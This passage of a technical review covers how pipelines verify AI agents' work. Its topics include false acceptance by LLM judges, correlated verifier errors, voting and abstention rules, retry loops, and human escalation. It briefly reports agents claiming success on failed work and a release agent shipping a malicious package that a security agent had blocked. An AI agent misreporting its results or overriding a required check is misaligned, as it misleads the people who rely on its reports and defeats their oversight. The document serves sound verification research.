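3. Once the shortened experiment has run on the agent's machine, a general layer searches the log for crashes, missing libraries and similar errors.
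4. If it finds none, a second layer looks for results specific to the task. For AdaLoRA, these include a new file that only one central part of the method produces.

Five models made 255 attempts, of which 181 failed. The general layer caught 82 of the failures. Used alone, it would have passed the other 99, a false acceptance rate of 55%. In 102 of the failed attempts, the agent itself decided it was finished, and in 60 of those it reported success. The three strongest models always ran a meaningful check before they stopped, but the check tested the wrong thing or its criteria were too loose.

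All 51 checks accepted the developers' own working installations, but that does not show how many faulty installations they would accept. Measuring this would require running the checks on deliberately broken installations. The shortened experiments also cannot establish that the full experiment would reproduce the paper's results. A builder can adapt the idea to other software by running a script that does one real job from start to finish on the deployed system.

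### Factual answers

Pipelines that write research reports often check that every claim has a citation. Suppose a report says that a trial enrolled 400 patients and halved their risk of stroke. The citation links to a working page on the right topic, but the page supports only the number of patients.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built a system that separates these questions:

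1. A program extracts the citations from the report.
2. It opens each link and records whether the page is available.
3. A person or a model judges whether the page is about the same topic as the claim.
4. The same judge compares the claim with what the page states.

For the strongest models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A tester that checked only whether links worked and pages were relevant would therefore pass many unsupported claims.

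The last step needs careful instructions. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs the judge to count a source as partial support if it covers only one part of the claim, and not to count a page that failed to load as a contradiction. The judge also gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the claim is true. It may use other sources only for the second verdict, so a citation that doesn't support the claim still fails even if other sources do.

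LLM judges are lenient here too. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims, and a model agreed with them 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, or roughly a quarter of all the claims, the model accepted a claim that the researchers did not. Agreement rose to 75% without the system that had produced most of the confusing claims.

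In a multi-agent pipeline, the agent that writes the report may copy an error from another agent's notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces such errors by comparing each sentence of the report with everything the writer received: the plan, the researcher agents' notes and the list of verified sources. If the sentence matches a note, the tester has to compare the note with its source. Neither comparison catches an error in the source.

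### The cost of writing the criteria down

All these designs need someone who knows what counts as success. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues point out that software cannot infer a postcondition from a call alone, so each new kind of action takes engineering work. *DeployBench* has only 51 tasks because each one needed a manual installation and its own check. The Universal Verifier contains about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, which an expert developed over three weeks.

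General expertise may not be enough to verify specialized claims. *DeepFact* (2026), which examines claims in research reports, found that a difficult claim could take hours to check. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of one branch of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on another.

Models can do part of the work. In a test by Orzechowski and colleagues, a model reconstructed the correct contract for all 112 requests, but the requests came from the same two templates as the contracts. When Rosset and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the Universal Verifier's prompts from scratch, it reached about 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time. It mostly adjusted details and missed the larger design changes that had helped the expert most. When the model started from the expert's finished version, it made further improvements, so the best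 approach may be to have an expert write the first criteria and a model refine them against labelled runs.

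## Combining several verifiers and acting on their verdicts

Any of the checks described so far can pass failed work, so builders often add a second verifier. How much it helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each verifier passes 20% of failed tasks, and the pipeline accepts work only if both pass it. If their errors are independent, the pipeline accepts 20% × 20% = 4% of failed tasks. If they always pass the same failures, it still accepts 20%, and the second verifier only adds cost.

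Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If *a* is the false acceptance rate of each verifier and *ρ* the correlation between their false acceptances, then

share of failed tasks that both pass = *a*² + *ρ* × *a* × (1 − *a*).

Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of LLM judges, which gives 7.4%. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives about 10%. Both averages cover all kinds of errors, so they are only a rough guide to false acceptances.

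Verifiers can all agree and still be wrong. All nine judges gave the wrong label on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. A second verifier is more likely to make different mistakes if it has different evidence. For example, a script that queries the database could be used alongside a model that reads the trace.

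### Any-approve, majority and unanimity

With three verifiers, the pipeline can accept work if any of them passes it, if a majority does, or only if all do. The table compares these rules for three hypothetical verifiers, each with a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10%. In the correlated columns, all three give the same verdict on a random 20% of tasks and err independently on the rest.

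| Rule | False acceptance, independent | False rejection, independent | False acceptance, correlation 0.2 | False rejection, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Any of three passes | 48.8% | 0.1% | 43.0% | 2.1% |
| Majority passes | 10.4% | 2.8% | 12.3% | 4.2% |
| All three pass | 0.8% | 27.1% | 4.6% | 23.7% |

Unanimity is the safest rule against false verification, but it rejects about a quarter of the good work. It also depends most on the verifiers being independent, since even this modest correlation makes its false acceptance rate nearly six times as high. Majority voting improves both rates, though it lets through far more failures than unanimity does. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) calls unanimity "pessimistic" voting and any-approve "optimistic" voting.

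Asking one verifier several times and taking the majority verdict can let more wrong answers through. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a constructed example in which the verifier passes 60% of wrong answers on three calls out of four, and the other 40% on one call in 20. A single call passes 47% of the wrong answers. A majority of many calls passes 60%, because it passes every wrong answer that a single call usually passes. If 40% of all answers are correct and the verifier passes 90% of those, the share of passed answers that are correct drops from 56% with a single call to 50% with the majority. Requiring five passes out of five would cut the share of wrong answers that pass to about 14%.

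A close vote is a good reason to run a further check. If three or more independent verifiers are each wrong 20% of the time, and half of all tasks have failed, a majority that leads by one vote is wrong in 20% of cases, while one that leads by three is wrong in 1.5%. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds, in a symmetric model, that extra checks are expected to help most on near ties. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes an existing system that calls Z3, a program that checks logical constraints, when five models split 3–2. But rechecking only close votes misses unanimous mistakes, so a builder should also check a random sample of unanimous passes.

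### A design built on consensus

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) relies on voting throughout. Its pipeline divides a job into small actions, and five agents running on different models carry out each one. A program groups similar answers, and a language model picks the best answer from the largest group. If the vote is too close, the pipeline adds agents, up to 13. The paper reports 3.4 defects per million actions, a manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma, using models that are each wrong 5% of the time.

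This figure comes from the binomial formula for the probability that most of the agents are wrong, not from a count of observed defects. The formula assumes that the agents' errors are independent. For five agents, it gives 0.116%, or about 1,160 defects per million. For 13, it gives about 1 per million, not 3.4.

The paper's own analysis of correlated errors leads to a much higher figure. With a correlation *ρ* and an individual error rate *p*, its upper limit is

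system error ≤ (1 − *ρ*) × (error if independent) + *ρ* × *p*.

Patel and colleagues estimate the correlation between different model families at about 0.08. The last term alone is then 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 defects per million, more than a thousand times the advertised rate. Increasing the number of agents from five to 13 lowers the limit only from about 5,100 defects per million to 4,000. They also claim that the design tolerates a correlation of 0.99, but their formula seems to calculate 1 − *ρ* instead of *ρ*. The correct solution for 13 agents allows a correlation of about 0.00005.

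The votes don't fit the independence assumption well either. Five independent agents that each err 5% of the time should produce a 3–2 split or worse in about 2% of actions, but Patel and colleagues report contested votes in 11%. Some actions may be hard for every model, or the program may have put equivalent answers in different groups.

Their design also assumes that when agents make mistakes, they usually give different wrong answers. This may hold for a calculation, but a tester judging failed work can be wrong only by passing it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct errors shared by all the agents. Voting may still have improved their pipeline, but confirming a rate of 3.4 defects per million with 95% confidence would require checking about 880,000 actions and finding no defects.

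### Reviewers with different specialities

Verifiers should make less similar mistakes if each looks for a different kind of fault. Rajan (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code Verification with Compound Vulnerability Detection*, tested this with four agents that use only static analysis to look for faults in correctness, security, performance and style. Rajan tried all 15 combinations of these agents on 29 code samples, 24 of them faulty.

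| Agents | Faulty samples caught (of 24) | Good samples flagged (of 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 19 | 2 | 75.9% |
| Security | 1 | 0 | 20.7% |
| Performance | 0 | 0 | 17.2% |
| Style | 0 | 0 | 17.2% |
| Correctness and performance | 20 | 2 | 79.3% |
| All four | 18 | 2 | 72.4% |

Rajan reports that using four agents improves accuracy by 39.7 percentage points over the average single agent, but that average includes two agents that passed every sample. The full system caught one fewer fault than the correctness agent alone, though a difference of one or two samples could easily be chance. On a larger set of 99 samples, the full system missed 17 of 71 faulty ones, a false acceptance rate of 24%, and wrongly flagged 14 of 28 good ones.

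Rajan cites low correlations between the agents' scores, from 0.05 to 0.25, as evidence that they find different faults. But an agent that finds almost nothing can also have a low correlation with the others, so a builder should measure how many more failures each new verifier catches and how much more good work it rejects.

When verifiers specialize in different requirements, work should have to meet every requirement. If a security reviewer finds a stolen password in the code, three passes for performance, style and correctness don't offset it. Voting makes sense among verifiers that judge the same requirement.

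### A panel that could not approve anything

Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, recorded every model call of a system that searched for proofs and found that its panel of verifiers had been broken most of the time. The system worked on an open problem about two parties who exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them. The question is what share of the communication the adversary can erase before the message is lost. Published results put the answer between 3/5 and 2/3. No proof assistant could check an answer, because most of the relevant mathematics does not exist in formal form. Language models had to judge the proofs instead:

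1. A prover agent writes an attempt.
2. A coordinator decides whether the attempt claims to be complete, but not whether it is correct.
3. If it does, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each review it, and all three must approve.
4. If a verifier returns an error or an answer that the program cannot read, the system records that verifier as not approving.

The researchers ran the system three times, each time with a different one of these models as the prover. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. Of 37 attempts, 12 reached the verifiers, ten from the run with Gemini and two from the run with Claude.

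| Verifier | Approved | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

In eight of the ten cases without a verdict, the program could not read a structured answer from Claude, and in the other two the call to the model failed. Approval was therefore impossible in 10 of 12 verification events, whatever the proof contained. The system reported no error, and its records looked the same as those of a unanimous rejection. The researchers suspected a problem in reading the model's output but had not found the cause.

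The fault did not change the outcome of these runs, because GPT-5.4 rejected all 12 attempts and one rejection was enough to fail an attempt. But a correct proof would also have failed, and nobody could have told this from the results.

The three approvals show a benefit of requiring unanimity. Each time, Gemini endorsed a claim that the answer is exactly 2/3, and GPT rejected it. A system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution to an open problem three times. But any rule requiring more than one approval would also have prevented this, so the three cases do not favour unanimity over a majority.

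Xu, Zheng and Han acknowledge that three runs on one problem, with 12 verification events, are too few for a meaningful confidence interval. No expert ruled on the three disputed approvals, so they are not confirmed false acceptances. The researchers also did not compare the panel with repeated reviews by one model, so the benefit may have come from using a different model, having a second review, or not letting a model grade its own work.

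The rejections caused another problem because an agent extracted reusable results from the reviews as well as the attempts. Of the 93 results it stored in a library, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. One review corrected a calculation to "p = 4/9, not 5/8", and the agent stored this as a separate result, without the faulty argument it referred to. Of the library's 1,469 answers to later provers, 174 cited at least one result of this kind. The researchers did not test whether this harmed later attempts, but a pipeline that reuses reviews should store each statement with the work it was about and the verdict on that work.

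### Recording abstentions

The proof-search system correctly withheld approval when a verifier crashed, but it recorded the crash as a rejection when it should have recorded an abstention. Each verifier in a pipeline needs three possible verdicts (pass, reject and abstain), and the pipeline needs a rule for combining them.

| Verdicts | Majority of three | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass, abstain | Accept | Undetermined |
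| Pass, reject, abstain | Undetermined | Reject |
| Pass, abstain, abstain | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Reject, reject, abstain | Reject | Reject |

When the result is "undetermined", the pipeline should alert the operator and withhold the work. It should not ignore abstentions and count only the remaining votes, because in the third row a single verifier would then decide the result.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends repeating the verification after an abstention instead of rejecting the work. Each repetition needs its own record, and the work and the verifier must stay the same. Otherwise, a pipeline that repeats an unreliable check until it passes will collect work that passed by luck. A high rate of abstentions suggests that a verifier needs repair. If each of three verifiers abstains independently on 5% of tasks, a unanimous panel will lack at least one verdict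 on about 14% of them.

A verifier can also return valid verdicts yet reject every solution to its task, as some *VerifierBench* programs did. Yin and colleagues found between 68 and 75 such programs in one batch of 222 written by GPT-6 Astra. If every verifier must approve a solution, one such program makes success impossible. Running each verifier on a known valid solution first would expose these programs.

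### Retry loops

Many pipelines send rejected work back to the worker and test it again, as ChatDev's review loop does. Each retry gives the worker another chance to solve the task, but also gives the tester another chance to accept failed work. If the worker never solves the task and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of false acceptance, the probability that the tester accepts a failed attempt is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% within five attempts and 89% within ten. If the tester instead gives the same verdict on every attempt at a task, the probability stays at 20%. Independent errors therefore increase the risk of false acceptance in a retry loop, although they reduce it in a panel that must accept unanimously.

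Retries are most harmful when the worker cannot complete some tasks. Suppose the worker has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at 50 of 100 tasks and no chance on the other 50. The tester passes all good work and 20% of failed work.

| Attempts allowed | Good results released | Failed results released | Share of releases that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 12 | 77% |
| 2 | 46 | 20 | 70% |
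| 3 | 47 | 27 | 64% |
| 5 | 48 | 36 | 57% |

The second attempt adds about six good results and eight failed ones. After that, nearly every result the loop adds is a false acceptance, because the easy tasks are no longer in the loop.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this effect in real programming tasks. Models wrote at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval. The benchmark's original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger test suite established which solutions were correct. Models found a passing solution to the easy problems within a few attempts, so the problems that needed more attempts were the hard ones, where false acceptances were more likely.

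For a single task, more attempts don't change the share of accepted attempts that are correct, because that share depends only on the worker's failure rate and the tester's two error rates. Stroebl and colleagues found that some weaker models, even with unlimited attempts, could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o because too many of their passing solutions were wrong.

They also calculated the best number of attempts when accepting a wrong solution does harm. If the harm was four times the value of a correct solution, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even with free computation. When the harm was greater, the best number was sometimes zero, meaning the model should not attempt the task at all. In the table above, a single attempt is already the best choice if one failed release cancels the value of one good release.

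The models are from 2024 or earlier, and false acceptances rose steeply for some and gradually for others. The tests were written by people and were assumed to reject no correct solution. Stroebl and colleagues studied fresh attempts without feedback, so the results may differ for a worker that learns why its last attempt failed.

A repair loop also cannot fix work that the tester passes the first time. In *Don't Read the Log* (2026), a judge examined 36 failed videos and sent those it rejected back for repair, for up to four rounds. If the judge wrongly accepts a fraction FAR of the failed videos in the first round, at most 1 − FAR can end up correct. When the judge could read the agent's log, about three quarters of the failures remained uncorrected. When it could not, the share of correct results rose to 86%. Improving the first check therefore helps more than adding rounds.

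Even a correct rejection helps only if the worker can repair the fault. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a condition for when a loop with one repair improves the result:

(1 − *p*) × *c* × *r* > *p* × *f* × *b*

Here *p* is the share of work that is correct at first, *c* the share of errors that the verifier catches, and *r* the share of caught errors that the worker repairs. The false rejection rate is *f*, and *b* is the share of wrongly rejected work that the worker then breaks. A loop that helps a weak worker may harm a better one. If *c* = 80%, *r* = 30%, *f* = 20% and *b* = 20%, the loop raises the share of correct work from 60% to 67% for one worker but lowers it from 90% to 89% for another.

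*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found little benefit from detecting errors and retrying. Its best policy raised accuracy from 27.8% to 29.0%, a gain that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). The diagnoses that guided the retries were right only 59% of the time.

### Consensus and warnings without effect

Agents that discuss a task may agree before they have checked the answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. Premature consensus occurred in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Consensus problems increased in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers.

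Debate mostly preserved the initial majority. When most agents were wrong at first, the group ended up wrong about twice as often as it recovered. Correct agents in the minority lost the argument in 13.5% of debates and changed the result in 5.8%. Using seven agents instead of three did not significantly improve results, but letting the agents retrieve documents cut failures on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

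The agents used open-weight models and answered benchmark questions, so the rates may not apply to stronger models or to software pipelines. Premature consensus was more common in failed debates, but that doesn't prove it caused the failures. Still, as a simple precaution, a builder can collect each verifier's verdict before it sees the others, and spend money on better evidence before adding more agents.

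Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. Some shared a goal, while others, such as buyers and sellers, had opposing interests. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Three of the failures they describe also matter for testers:

- No agent ever fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim. Agents did sometimes repeat calculations.
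- Agents counted unchecked reports as corroboration. One lead agent wrote "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" about text that another agent had quoted to it, without opening any of the four sources. All four depended on one agent's account.
- Agents detected a problem and nothing happened. An agent responsible for security marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway.

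Checks took place only where the system forced them, for instance through a program that compared two outputs and reported a failure. Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only that these failures occur, not how often, and they relied partly on automated labels. The malicious package shows that a correct verdict is not enough. The release program should be unable to run while a required check is failing, so that no agent has to decide whether to act on the failure.

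### Choosing what to do

After combining the verdicts, the pipeline has four options.

| Decision | When to choose it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Every required check has passed, and the remaining risk of failure is small | The harm from any failed work that gets through |
| Reject | A direct check of a task criterion has failed, or failure is very likely | Another attempt, and the delay or damage if the work was good |
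| Gather more evidence | A verifier has abstained, the verdicts conflict, or a further check could change the decision | Computation and time |
| Pass to a person | The evidence is still unclear, or the attempts have run out | The person's time, and a delay |

A builder can decide when to accept work, reject it or send it to a person by comparing expected costs. Suppose that releasing failed work costs €200, rejecting good work costs €20, and a reliable human review costs €15. If *q* is the probability that the work has failed, accepting it costs €200 × *q* on average and rejecting it costs €20 × (1 − *q*). Accepting is cheapest when *q* is below 7.5%, rejecting is cheapest when *q* is above 25%, and human review is cheapest in between. The builder can estimate *q* from runs with known outcomes that received the same combination of verdicts, without assuming that the verifiers' errors are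 independent.

At *q* = 15%, the pipeline would therefore pay €15 for a review. Suppose instead that it can first run another check that costs €1, has a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10%, and makes errors independently of the earlier checks. If the new check passes the work, *q* falls to 4% and the pipeline can accept it. If the check rejects the work, *q* rises to 59% and the pipeline can reject it. The average cost, including the check, is €8.70. If the new check always repeats the earlier verdict, *q* stays at 15% and the extra €1 is wasted.

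A tester must not change the outcome it is checking. If it repeats a payment to see whether it works, it may pay twice, so it should read the state instead, as in the procedure by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues.

The pipeline also needs a limit on attempts, and reaching it should never count as a pass. The person who takes over should receive the request, the finished work, the failed checks and any abstentions. Ideally, they would try the work before reading the verifiers' arguments.
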